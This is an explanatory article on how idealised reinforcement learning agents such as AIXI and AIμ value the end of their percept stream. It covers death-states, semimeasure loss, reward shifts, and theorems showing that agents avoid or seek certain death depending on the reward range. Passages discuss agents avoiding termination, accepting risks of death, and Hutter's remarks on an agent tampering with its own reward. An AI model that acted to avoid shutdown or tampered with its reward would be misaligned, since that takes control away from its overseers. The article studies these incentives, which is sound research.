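# How reinforcement learning agents treat the end of their percepts

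## What does it mean for an agent's percepts to end?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from reward, such as a chess program or a robot's controller. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behavior to make its total score as high as it can. Its inputs arrive one after another, and the basic theory assumes that there is always a next one. But actual agents stop, for example when a game ends, a battery runs out, or an operator switches the machine off.

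How an agent behaves before its percepts end depends on how its mathematics treats the percepts that never arrive. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that an idealised agent avoids certain and immediate death if none of its rewards is negative, and seeks it if all of them are. But several different events are called endings, and the result does not apply to all of them.

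### The cycle of action and percept

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a humanoid robot, similar to Honda's ASIMO, controlled by a learning agent. At each time step, the agent selects an action, such as a command to a limb motor or the loudspeaker. The environment returns an observation (the camera image, microphone signal and other sensor readings) and a reward, a single number. Hutter suggests that the reward should combine the robot's own condition, such as its battery charge, with reward and punishment from a teacher. The observation and reward together make up one percept, after which the next cycle begins.

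"Environment" here means everything outside the rule that selects the actions, including the robot's motors, camera and battery, and whatever device computes the reward.

The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, and in this theory an agent is nothing more than its policy. The percept stream is the sequence of all percepts the agent will ever receive, and it may be finite or infinite.

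The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come. If the stream goes on for ever, the plain sum can be infinite, and then a robot that earns 1 per step does no worse than one that earns 2. Theorists therefore usually scale down each later reward by a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the robot receives the same reward three times and nothing after that, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Since the agent cannot be sure which rewards will come, it compares policies by their value, which is the expected return, or the average return over possible futures weighted by their probability.

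Many tasks divide into episodes, which are stretches of interaction that each end before the next starts afresh. In chess, each game is an episode. Other tasks, such as controlling a power station, have no natural break.

Textbook theory also gives the agent a state, which describes the environment so completely that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. An absorbing state is one that the agent can never leave. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example called the Last Moment problem. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is absorbing, and every further step there brings a reward of −1. An absorbing state can therefore carry any reward, although the end of an episode is usually represented as an absorbing state with a reward of 0.

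### An agent with nothing but its history

A robot in a building doesn't receive such a state. Its camera may show a white wall that could be in any of a dozen corridors. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that theorists who want an agent to succeed across a vast array of environments cannot rely on the usual simplifying assumptions about states. In the general theory, the agent receives only its history. An environment here is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action.

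The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Hutter devised as a definition of ideal learning. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an introduction to the model, assumes only that the environment is sampled from a computable distribution. AIXI's hypothesis class is the set of all computer programs that read actions and print percepts, each a candidate for the true environment. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler environments count for more. As percepts arrive, AIXI discards every program that would have printed different ones in response to the same actions. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. The same method handles random environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

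Suppose only two programs have survived (there are always infinitely many), one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If pressing a green button brings a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer, the press has an expected reward of 0.8. AIXI does this calculation for whole futures. For each action, it averages over the percepts that might follow, assumes it will then take the best action given those percepts, averages again, and so on to the end of its lifetime. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

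Theorists often study a simpler agent, AIμ, which already knows the true environment μ and only has to plan. This lets them examine how an ending affects an agent's choices separately from how the agent learns about it.

AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can run it, but Hutter reports that an approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a small form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The full definition is useful mainly because it is exact. One can sometimes prove what AIXI would do where one could only guess about a real robot, and this includes how it would act towards its own end. Some of AIXI's candidate programs print percepts for a while and then print nothing more, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts may sum to less than one. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure.

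### Four events that people call an ending

Suppose the owners of Hutter's robot have booked a test hall for 1,000 time steps, and a computer halts the trial after step 1,000. The robot has a fixed horizon, because nothing it does can change when the trial ends. Hutter's simplest version of AIXI also has a fixed horizon, since its designer chooses its lifetime of m cycles beforehand.

Whether the robot can detect a fixed horizon depends on its input. An agent that keeps its whole history can count its steps and, if it knows the limit, work out how many remain. An agent that sees only the present state can't do this, so the cut-off looks to it like a random event that could happen anywhere, as Pardo and colleagues explain. The apparent probability depends on how the agent behaves. If it spends every trial of T steps in its starting place, the trial seems to end there with probability 1/T at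 each step, but if it always moves away, the trial never seems to end there. The agent can therefore mistake a fixed horizon for one that its actions control.

Suppose instead that the robot falls down a lift shaft. Its camera and computer still work, but no movement will get it out, and from now on it receives the same picture of the same wall, and the same reward, at every step. It has entered an absorbing state. Since the history-based theory has no states, Martin and colleagues define the situation through percepts. An agent is in a death-state if, whatever actions it takes, it receives one particular percept with probability 1 at every step from then on. Because percepts keep coming, the agent has something to register. After ten thousand identical percepts it may be nearly sure that it is stuck, though no finite record can rule out that the next will differ.

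If a press instead crushes the robot's computer, no percept follows the agent's last action. Martin and colleagues explain that the cycle must then halt because a policy is formally defined only on histories that end in a percept, so without a new percept there is no next action. The agent registers no gap or darkness. Its last percept looked like any other when it arrived, and only an onlooker can see that it was the last. Martin and colleagues therefore observe that the agent can never learn from its own death.

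A robot with a broken camera still receives percepts. If a blow to the head destroys the camera, the image turns black, but a black image is a percept too. The cycle of percepts and actions continues, and an onlooker would see the robot still walking about. The robot can register the change and may even find the cause, for instance by switching on a lamp and noticing that the image stays black while the microphone picks up the click. The stream of percepts stops only when the robot receives nothing at all, which is easy to confuse with seeing nothing.

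These cases are less distinct than the examples suggest. The definition of a death-state depends only on the percepts the agent receives, so if the blow had also permanently disabled every other sensor and fixed the reward at a constant, the robot's percepts would fit the definition even if it kept walking round the hall. The robot under the press could be described either as receiving no further percepts or as receiving the same death-percept forever, and inspecting the wreck would not show which description is right.

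People who train simulated walkers routinely have to distinguish a fixed horizon from an absorbing state. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes the usual arrangements. In the task HalfCheetah, only a time limit stops the trial, by default after 1,000 steps, whereas trials in Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid also stop when the figure falls over. Treating the time limit like a fall is a problem when the designer wants a walker that keeps going indefinitely, because the agent learns as though no reward lay beyond the limit. Pardo and colleagues corrected this by adding, at each time-out, an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Their simulated hopper, trained in episodes of only 200 steps, then hopped for at least a million steps.

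### When an ending bears on a choice

A fixed horizon can greatly affect an agent's behavior. In the Last Moment problem with five steps, an agent that jumps at once gains 1 and then loses 4, for a total of −3, while an agent that waits and jumps on the last step ends with 1. Pardo and colleagues also trained a hopper whose input included the time remaining. It learned to throw itself forward just before the cut-off, in what they call a "photo finish", because the fall that would have followed was outside the trial and could not reduce its reward. Yet agents in both tasks have no reason to avoid the cut-off or hasten it, because it comes at the same step under every policy.

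Things change once actions can alter when the end comes. Wyeth and Hutter construct a small "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a probability of 1/2 that the stream stops before the reward arrives. Rewards count for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. An agent that always takes action 1 has the value

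1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always takes action 2 receives its first reward with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, and so on, which gives

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The better-paid action loses because it shortens the stream.

If the stream instead stops with probability 1/2 at every step, whichever action the agent takes, action 2 still yields 2/3 but action 1 yields only 1/3. The agent should then take action 2, which has the higher reward. It would also take action 2 if the stream never stopped, since the values would be 2 for action 2 and 1 for action 1. An unavoidable risk of this kind works like a heavier discount. It can make later rewards count for less relative to early ones, but the agent can't reduce the risk by choosing a different action.

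Many tasks have both kinds of ending. Pardo and colleagues describe a vehicle stuck in a queue, nine places from an exit that brings the only reward. Staying in line has a 50% chance of moving it up one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The agent can influence the risk of collision but not the time limit, and how much risk is worth taking depends on how much time is left. An agent with a clock in its input learned to adjust its mix of the two actions to the remaining time and distance. Agents without a clock settled on various worse mixes.

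Each of these calculations depends on how the agent's own model represents the ending. If Hutter's robot assigns the same chance of ending to every action, it will walk under the press for a small reward, no matter how deadly the press actually is.

When such an agent compares its options, what value does it give to a percept stream that has stopped? And can it work out from its history which actions would stop the stream? Hutter's remarks about his robot depend on the answers to both questions. He thinks the robot is unlikely to take "drugs", by which he means tampering with its own reward, because it would die and its long-term reward would be small. This assumes that AIXI would predict its death and that death would count as little reward. Hutter also says that AIXI would probably kill itself if its teachers had raised it to expect a heaven of maximal reward for ever, and would refrain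 if they had raised it to expect a hell.

AIXI may also fail to foresee the end of its percepts because its model places its own decision-making outside the environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist in this sense. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this kind of agent with Alexei, who plays a video game and interacts with it only through the screen and buttons. It contrasts him with Emmy, who is made of the same stuff as the world she acts in and has to reason about herself as part of it. Alexei can lose the game, but his model of it cannot represent damage to his own brain. Researchers still dispute whether AIXI could nevertheless learn that an anvil falling on its hardware would end its percepts.

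## Why does an ended stream count as zero reward forever?

An ended stream has a value of zero in both textbook reinforcement learning and the theory of AIXI, but for different reasons. In textbooks, the zero is a convention chosen so that one formula covers both tasks that end and tasks that don't. In the theory of AIXI, it is a side effect of how the theory adds up rewards when some of the agent's hypotheses stop predicting. Martin and colleagues spelled this out in 2016, sixteen years after Hutter introduced the agent.

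### The textbook's absorbing state

The field's standard textbook is Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the return as a plain sum of rewards for tasks with episodes and as a discounted sum for tasks that never end. To cover both with one notation, Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state that yields only zero rewards.

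Their example is an episode of three steps, each with a reward of 1. With the absorbing state added, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The first three rewards add up to the same return as the whole infinite sequence, which is 3 without discounting or 2.71 with γ = 0.9. Any constant other than zero would change the total. If each step in the absorbing state gave a reward of 0.1, the discounted return would rise from 2.71 to about 3.44, and the undiscounted return would be infinite.

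Backward calculations also start from this zero. The return at any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return one step later, and this equation holds on the last step of an episode only if the return from the terminal state is zero. In the chapter's golf example, each stroke gives a reward of −1, and the terminal state is the ball in the hole, with a value of 0. A player who uses only a putter can hole the ball in one stroke from anywhere on the green, so the green has a value of −1. Places from which one putt reaches the green have a value of −2, and counting back to the tee gives −6.

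Some endings can be better than others even though every terminal state has a value of zero, because the reward for the last step can differ. A chess program that earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss enters the same terminal state either way, but receives a different reward for its final move. A designer can therefore discourage a particular ending by penalizing the step that leads to it, though some tasks work without a penalty. In one version of pole balancing, the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. It earns 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, and the episode ends when the pole falls. The fall carries no penalty, but the agent still has a reason to prevent it, because it can earn nothing more in that episode.

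### Discounting as a chance of stopping

The discount factor can itself stand for a chance that the stream ends, with nothing afterwards. Suppose that after each step the stream continues with probability γ and stops with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does, and that the agent simply adds up its rewards without discounting them. The first reward is certain to arrive. The second arrives only if the stream survives one chance of stopping, which has probability γ, and the third only if it survives two, which has probability γ². If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards that the agent would receive in a stream that kept going, its expected total is

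r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

If a stream continues with probability γ after each step, its expected total reward equals the discounted return of the same stream if it never stopped. With γ = 0.9, the stream lasts ten steps on average, so a reward of 1 per step gives an expected total of 10, which is also the discounted value of receiving 1 per step forever.

Shwartz (2001), in *Death and Discounting*, accordingly describes the discount factor as a model of a random lifetime. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) restates the result in the textbook's terms: at every step, the agent has probability 1 − γ of entering an absorbing state with zero reward. In this special case, a different reward at the end need not change what the agent does. A single undiscounted bonus on stopping would raise the value of every policy by the same amount,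 because the stream is certain to stop eventually and the agent can't influence when.

*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) interprets the discount factor γ as the probability that a process with a random lifetime survives each time step. It rejects the usual reason for discounting, that it keeps an infinite sum finite, because this doesn't explain what the discount factor means. One of its examples is a process with hourly time steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,200 hours, so γ^175,200 must equal 0.7, which makes γ about 0.999998. A factor of 0.9 would suit a machine that lasts ten hours on average.

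The paper calls this a coarse model of a finite lifetime because it gives every state and action the same risk of stopping. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria* notes that the model may therefore be inaccurate when stopping depends on what the agent does. An example would be Hutter's robot beside an open lift shaft.

Shwartz studied objectives that combine several discounted costs, each with its own discount factor, and showed that in general they model processes with partial information, not simply processes with several time scales. For example, an agent might maximize the average of two returns from the same rewards, one discounted by 0.9 and the other by 0.5. It would have the same objective if a coin toss at the start decided whether the stream would survive each step with probability 0.9 or 0.5, and the agent wasn't told the result.

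Discounting also gives little weight to distant endings. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies tasks where an agent must keep its chance of survival high. Requiring this at every future step would take infinitely many constraints, so the paper uses a single constraint on survival at a random time. This amounts to averaging the chance of survival over all steps, with less weight on later ones. With γ = 0.9, an agent certain to survive for 44 steps and be dead from then on has an average of about 0.99.

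### Programs that stop printing

In AIXI, the zero reward after an ending comes from the candidate programs that stop printing. The textbook convention of an absorbing state with a reward of zero doesn't explain it, because the general theory has no states.

Those programs can't simply be left out, because no algorithm can identify them all. For any computer program p, we can write an environment that prints one percept, runs p, and prints the rest of its percepts only once p finishes. If p runs for ever, the second percept never comes. An algorithm that could recognise every environment that stops printing could therefore determine whether an arbitrary program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Watching the environment doesn't help either, since a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print something on the next. As Wyeth and Hutter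 explain, a theorist who wants to list all the predictors therefore has to accept the defective ones too.

The probabilities that come out of such a list form a semimeasure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, define a semimeasure as a function ν that gives every finite string x a number ν(x) between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the sequence begins with x. The function has to meet one condition:

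ν(x) ≥ the sum of ν(xa) over every symbol a that could come next.

In an ordinary probability measure the two sides are equal, because a sequence that begins with x must continue somehow. In a semimeasure the right-hand side may be smaller. Suppose that a sequence of 0s and 1s begins with 1 with probability 0.5, with 10 with probability 0.2 and with 11 with probability 0.2. If the missing 0.1 represents an ending, it belongs to the sequence that consists of a single 1 and then stops. After a 1, then, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.4. The semimeasure loss is the remaining 0.2. (Wyeth and Hutter's definition uses the undivided figure, 0.1.)

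AIXI inherited semimeasures from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Solomonoff's prior for a string x is the probability that a universal computer prints something beginning with x when its input is a series of fair coin tosses. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the continuations add up to less than the probability of x. One can approximate the prior from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight once it has printed x. The running total never falls, but one can't be sure how much further it will rise. AIXI uses a version of this prior in which the programs also take actions as input, and the probability of a percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

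Theorists can define a prior that counts only programs that print forever. But Leike and Hutter report that this prior is not limit computable, meaning no algorithm can produce a series of guesses that always settles on the right value. They consider limit computability the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, since an ideal that nobody can approximate would be useless as a guide to practical research. Another option is normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the next percept to sum to one, but Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. AIXI therefore uses semimeasures for computational reasons. Leike and Hutter explicitly decline to debate whether it is reasonable to suppose that an environment might end.

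An agent can face a very hard choice when its environment may end. In one of Leike and Hutter's proofs, action α gives a reward of 1/2 at every step from then on. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every step if a certain search succeeds, and otherwise leads to the end of the environment. To choose well, the agent would have to know the outcome of a search that may never finish.

### From a missing percept to a death-state

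Martin and colleagues gave the missing probability a meaning. They define the loss at time t as

L = 1 − (the sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts, given the history and the latest action)

and take L to be the probability that the agent dies at t, in the sense that the environment produces no percept. Researchers dispute whether the loss really is a chance of death, but the definition can describe any pattern of risk. If the risk of death is 1% at the first step, 5% at the second and zero after that, some semimeasure has exactly those losses, and in fact infinitely many do.

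Martin and colleagues' other definition of death uses the death-state. What the agent observes there makes no difference, but the reward determines how good or bad it is to be there. An environment could contain a death-state and also lose probability, so an agent might apparently die in two different ways. To resolve this, they take an environment μ with missing probability and build a counterpart, μ′, in which none is missing, so there is always a next percept. They add a death-percept with a reward of 0. Every ordinary percept keeps the probability it had in μ, and the death-percept gets the rest. Once the death-percept has appeared, it appears at every later step with probability 1.

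By Theorem 5, every policy has the same value in μ as in μ′. The proof splits the expected reward at each future step k according to whether the percept at that step is an ordinary one or the death-percept. Futures with an ordinary percept at step k have the same probabilities and rewards as in μ. Futures with the death-percept add nothing, because their reward at that step is zero, so the total equals the value in μ. Since this holds for every policy, a policy that is best in one environment is also best in the other.

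In the extreme case, an action has a loss of 1, which makes the end certain and immediate. Such an action has a value of zero (Lemma 6), because every possible next percept has probability 0 and so every term in the sum is 0. This holds whatever the size or sign of the agent's other rewards. An agent that would otherwise earn 100 per step would therefore avoid the end, while one that would otherwise lose 100 per step would seek it.

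The definition of μ′ includes the zero explicitly, whereas μ contains no such number. The value of a policy is the sum of the rewards that might arrive, each weighted by its probability and its discount. A percept that never arrives adds no term to this sum, which has the same effect as adding a zero. Martin and colleagues observe that the agent behaves as if the death-reward were zero, although that value is "nowhere explicitly represented". They add that an agent can therefore reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly, let alone in a form its designers could recognise.

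### A worked example

Suppose that in each cycle the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and that otherwise the stream ends. The semimeasure loss is 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the value V of being in this situation satisfies

V = 0.8 × (1 + 0.9V).

With probability 0.8, the agent gets a reward of 1 and is back where it started one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives V = 0.8(1 + 0.9V). Collecting terms gives 0.28V = 0.8, so V is about 2.86. The equation has no term for the 0.2 probability that the stream ends.

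Now suppose that the agent enters a death-state instead, with a death-reward of d at every step. From its first death-percept onwards it receives d + 0.9d + 0.81d + …, which comes to 10d. The equation becomes

V = 0.8 × (1 + 0.9V) + 0.2 × 10d,

and therefore V = (0.8 + 2d)/0.28.

| Death-reward per step, d | Value, V |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 2.86 |
| −0.4 | 0 |
| −1 | −4.29 |

With d = 0 the value is the same as for the missing percept, as Theorem 5 requires. With d = 1 the value is 10, because the agent receives 1 at every step whether it is alive or dead. With d = −1 the value is negative, although every reward before death is positive. The risk of death and the rewards before it are the same in all four rows. A designer who uses a death-state has to choose d, whereas an agent that models the ending as missing probability automatically gets the value for d = 0.

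In this example, the risk of ending acts like extra discounting. Each further step multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.8 for the chance of survival and by 0.9 for the discount, or by 0.72 altogether. An agent with a discount factor of 0.72 and no risk of ending would value a reward of 1 per step at 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.57. Here the stream may end before the first reward, so the value is 0.8 times that, which is again 2.86.

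### Rewards earned before the end

Theorem 5 depends on how one defines value. Hutter's 2005 book defines it for an infinite horizon by multiplying the total discounted reward of each history of length m by the probability of the whole history, adding up the results, and letting m grow without limit. Leike and Hutter call this the iterative value function. A history that ends after two steps drops out of the sum once m reaches three, and the rewards from its first two steps drop out with it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also explains the definition with an agent that dies after two steps, and points out that the choice of definition matters only for semimeasures.

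In the worked example, the stream survives for m steps with probability 0.8^m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows, while the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10. The iterative value is therefore 0 instead of 2.86, even though the agent receives four rewards on average.

Leike and Hutter prove that an agent using the iterative definition can miss almost all of the available reward. In their example, action α brings a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Action β brings a tiny reward, say 0.01, and then zero reward forever. An agent that maximised expected reward would take α. Under the iterative definition, which Leike and Hutter say "conditions on surviving forever", α has a value of 0, so the agent takes β and receives a hundredth as much.

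Leike and Hutter replace it with the recursive value function, which weights each reward by the probability that the agent gets far enough to receive it, so an ending removes only later rewards. The equations in the worked example use this definition, as do Martin and colleagues. Leike and Hutter's main reason for the change was again computability. If no reward is negative, adding more future steps never lowers the total, which helps make a nearly optimal version of AIXI limit computable.

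Even under the recursive definition, the zero depends on value being a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter describe the rule as giving the agent the partial sum it has collected when the interaction stops. They also study agents that pursue something other than total reward, using a utility function that scores each whole history. The designer of such an agent might score every history that goes on forever. If the missing probability stands for an ending, the designer must also score every history that stops, because there is no running total to use as the score.

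## When does a value of zero make an agent avoid the end, and when seek it?

Since a certain and immediate end is worth zero, an agent avoids it if some other action has a positive value, and chooses it if every other action has a negative value. Its choice therefore depends on where its designer put zero on the reward scale, which is often arbitrary. A designer who wants a robot to prefer charging its battery to hitting a wall could score the two events 1 and 0, or 0 and −1, or 101 and 100. All three scales make charging better by 1, but they differ in how each event compares with the end.

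### What a reward shift adds

A reward shift adds the same constant, c, to every reward the agent receives while its stream continues. If the stream never ends, the shift raises the value of every policy by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ),

which is 10c when γ = 0.9. Since all policies gain the same amount, the best policy stays the best. Sutton and Barto set the proof as an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, and then ask whether the same is true of a task with episodes, such as running a maze.

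It isn't, because a stream of T steps collects c only T times. The extra return is c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). If T is uncertain, the value of a policy changes by

c(1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ),

where E[γ^T] is the average of γ^T over the lengths that the stream might have under that policy. An endless stream has γ^T = 0 and collects the full 10c. A stream of five steps collects only 4.0951c. A positive shift therefore favors policies that make the stream longer, and a negative shift favors those that make it shorter. If the agent's actions have no effect on T, as with a fixed horizon, the shift is harmless again.

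Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change whether an agent avoids or seeks the end, because it multiplies the value of every policy by that number and leaves the value of an ended stream at zero.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studies algorithms that estimate the average reward per step and subtract it from each reward, which speeds up learning in tasks that never end. In one such task, an agent decides which jobs to admit to a set of servers. The researchers made five versions by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The ranking of policies was the same in all five, but a standard learning algorithm behaved very differently across versions because it had to learn the large constant as well as the differences between actions. With centering, it behaved much the same in all of them.

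But Naik and colleagues warn against subtracting the average reward in episodic problems. In their example, an agent in a grid receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to take the shortest route. The average reward is −1, and subtracting it makes every reward 0, so all policies become equally good, including those that never reach the goal.

A more general result shows what goes wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a designer can add certain rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) on each step. When one adds up these payments with discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving

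γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state).

The starting term is the same for every policy. The final term shrinks to zero if the stream never ends, but it remains in an episode, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies it as the term that can change the best policy. A reward shift is the special case in which every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), and substituting this value into the expression gives the shift formula.

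*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly includes a condition on the final state when it extends the theorem to episodes. One way to meet such a condition is to set the final state's potential to zero. If c is added to every reward and γ = 0.9, this means adding 10c instead of c on the last step, to make up for the additions that the agent will miss after the end. If the episode ends without a percept, there is no last reward to add this to.

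### Finish, quit or loiter

Suppose a delivery robot with a discount factor of 0.9 has three options. It can finish its delivery, which gives a reward of 10 on the fifth step and then ends the stream. It can quit, which ends the stream at once, before any reward arrives. Or it can loiter in the corridor forever. All other rewards are 0, and the designer adds c to the reward on every step.

Finishing has a value of 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.561 from the delivery plus 4.0951c from the shift. Quitting has a value of 0 for any c, and loitering has a value of 10c.

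| c | Finish | Quit | Loiter | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.63 | 0 | −20 | Quit |
| −1 | 2.47 | 0 | −10 | Finish |
| 0 | 6.56 | 0 | 0 | Finish |
| 1 | 10.66 | 0 | 10 | Finish |
| 2 | 14.75 | 0 | 20 | Loiter |

The robot quits when 6.561 + 4.0951c is negative, that is, when c is below about −1.60. The discounted penalties over the five steps then outweigh the discounted reward for delivery. The robot loiters when 9c exceeds 10, that is, when c is above about 1.11. Finishing brings an extra 10 on the fifth step but gives up c on every later step, and those later rewards are worth 9c when discounted to the fifth step.

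For any c between the two thresholds, the robot does what its designer intended. This includes c = −1, where four of the five rewards on the way to the delivery are negative. The robot continues because the total is still positive. An agent compares whole futures, so the sign of the next reward alone doesn't determine whether it will end its stream.

If every step after the end also gave a reward of c, each option would gain exactly 10c, and the robot would finish its delivery whatever c was. The problem arises because adding c shifts the other rewards while the value of the end stays at zero, as Martin and colleagues point out for AIμ, the agent that knows its environment.

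### The same switches in a grid

The chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives a well-known example of these switches. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. The top-right square is an exit worth 1, and the square directly below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is. Rewards are not discounted, and every square other than the exits has the same reward, R.

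| Reward per step, R | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the exit worth 1, at some risk of falling into the other |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round from the bottom row, with a little risk left |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of entering the −1 exit |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

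Russell and Norvig leave the policies for the other ranges to *Exercise 17.7*, with the hint that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with R. A policy's value is R times the expected number of steps, plus the expected reward at the exit. Suppose one policy reached the −1 exit in 4 steps and another reached the +1 exit in 8. Their values would be 4R − 1 and 8R + 1, which are equal at R = −0.5. Below that, the quick route to the bad exit would be better. Without discounting, adding c to R changes a policy's value by c times the expected number of steps, so the change is always larger for policies that take more steps.

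The agent's caution also varies by degrees between the extremes. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, calculates the choice in the third square of the bottom row when the reward per step, R, is −0.04. Going left, the long way round, has an expected value of 0.651, and going up, past the bad exit, has 0.632. A slightly worse reward per step would reverse the order. When R is between −0.0221 and 0, the agent is so cautious that, beside the −1 exit, it walks straight into the wall on the opposite side, because it can then move only by slipping sideways. It slips with probability 0.2, so it needs five attempts on average to move.

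At the other extreme, when R is below −1.6284, Gao's map shows the agent heading for the nearest exit from every square but one. From the square beside the −1 exit, the agent still goes up towards the +1 exit, because this is better on average. This exception holds only near the threshold. At R = −2, solving the equations for the neighboring squares gives about −3.6 for stepping into the −1 exit and −3.9 for going up, so the agent steps into the −1 exit.

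The grid agent never leaves if R is above zero, whereas the delivery robot loiters only when c exceeds 1.11, because the robot discounts future rewards and the grid agent does not. Without discounting, any positive reward collected forever has an infinite total, which no exit can match. The robot's threshold for loitering is 10(1 − γ)/γ, which is 1.11 when γ = 0.9 but only about 0.10 when γ = 0.99, and approaches zero as γ approaches 1. Making an agent more farsighted therefore allows a smaller positive reward per step to keep it from finishing its task.

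### When AIμ avoids or seeks certain death

Martin and colleagues proved two results of this kind for AIμ. Both concern an action with a semimeasure loss of 1, which means no percept will follow it. Both also assume that the agent always has at least one action with a nonzero value, because otherwise it would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

By Theorem 7, if rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain and immediate death. In the proof, the fatal action has a value of 0. Some other action has a nonzero value, which must be positive because no reward is negative. AIμ takes the action with the highest value, so it doesn't take the fatal one.

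Theorem 8 covers rewards that are bounded and strictly negative. If at least one action leads to certain and immediate death, AIμ will take such an action. The fatal action has a value of exactly 0, while any action that might lead to another percept has a value below 0, because it might bring a negative reward and can't bring a positive one.

Martin and colleagues describe the change as a shift of the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], which turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. But Theorem 8 excludes rewards of 0, which the range [−1, 0] allows. If AIμ can reach a safe place where it receives a reward of 0 at every step forever, staying there has the same value as dying, and the theorem doesn't determine which it will choose.

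They call the dependence on the reward range surprising, because shifting the rewards makes no difference when an agent models its environment with probabilities that sum to one. The textbook's maze exercise makes it less surprising, because an environment whose probabilities sum to less than one behaves like an episodic task.

The word "immediate" matters in both theorems, because an agent whose rewards are all negative may still not seek a death that takes several steps to reach. Suppose AIμ receives −1 at every step if it stays where it is, which has a value of −10 when γ = 0.9. It can reach a fatal drop only by crossing hot ground, where it receives −10 on each of three steps. Crossing has a value of −10 − 9 − 8.1 = −27.1, so AIμ stays. If it were already at the edge, with death one action away, Theorem 8 would apply and it would jump.

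The last reward can also outweigh the benefit of stopping. Sutton and Barto describe a version of the pole-balancing task in which every reward is 0 except for a −1 when the pole falls, which ends the episode. If the pole falls on step K, the discounted return is −γ^(K−1). With γ = 0.9, this is −1 for a fall on the first step and about −0.39 for a fall on the tenth. The agent therefore does best by keeping the pole up as long as it can, though it never receives a positive reward. Theorem 8 doesn't apply here, since most of the rewards are 0 and the fall itself brings a percept with a reward of −1.

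### Positive rewards and a gamble

Theorem 7 says nothing about an action that might kill the agent but probably won't. Suppose an agent can receive a safe reward of 1 at every step forever, worth 10 when γ = 0.9. It can replace one step with a gamble. With probability p the stream ends at once. Otherwise the agent receives 5 and then goes back to its safe reward. The gamble is worth

(1 − p) × (5 + 0.9 × 10) = 14(1 − p).

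This exceeds 10 whenever p is below 2/7, so an agent whose rewards are all positive will accept up to about a 29% chance of dying for an immediate gain of 4.

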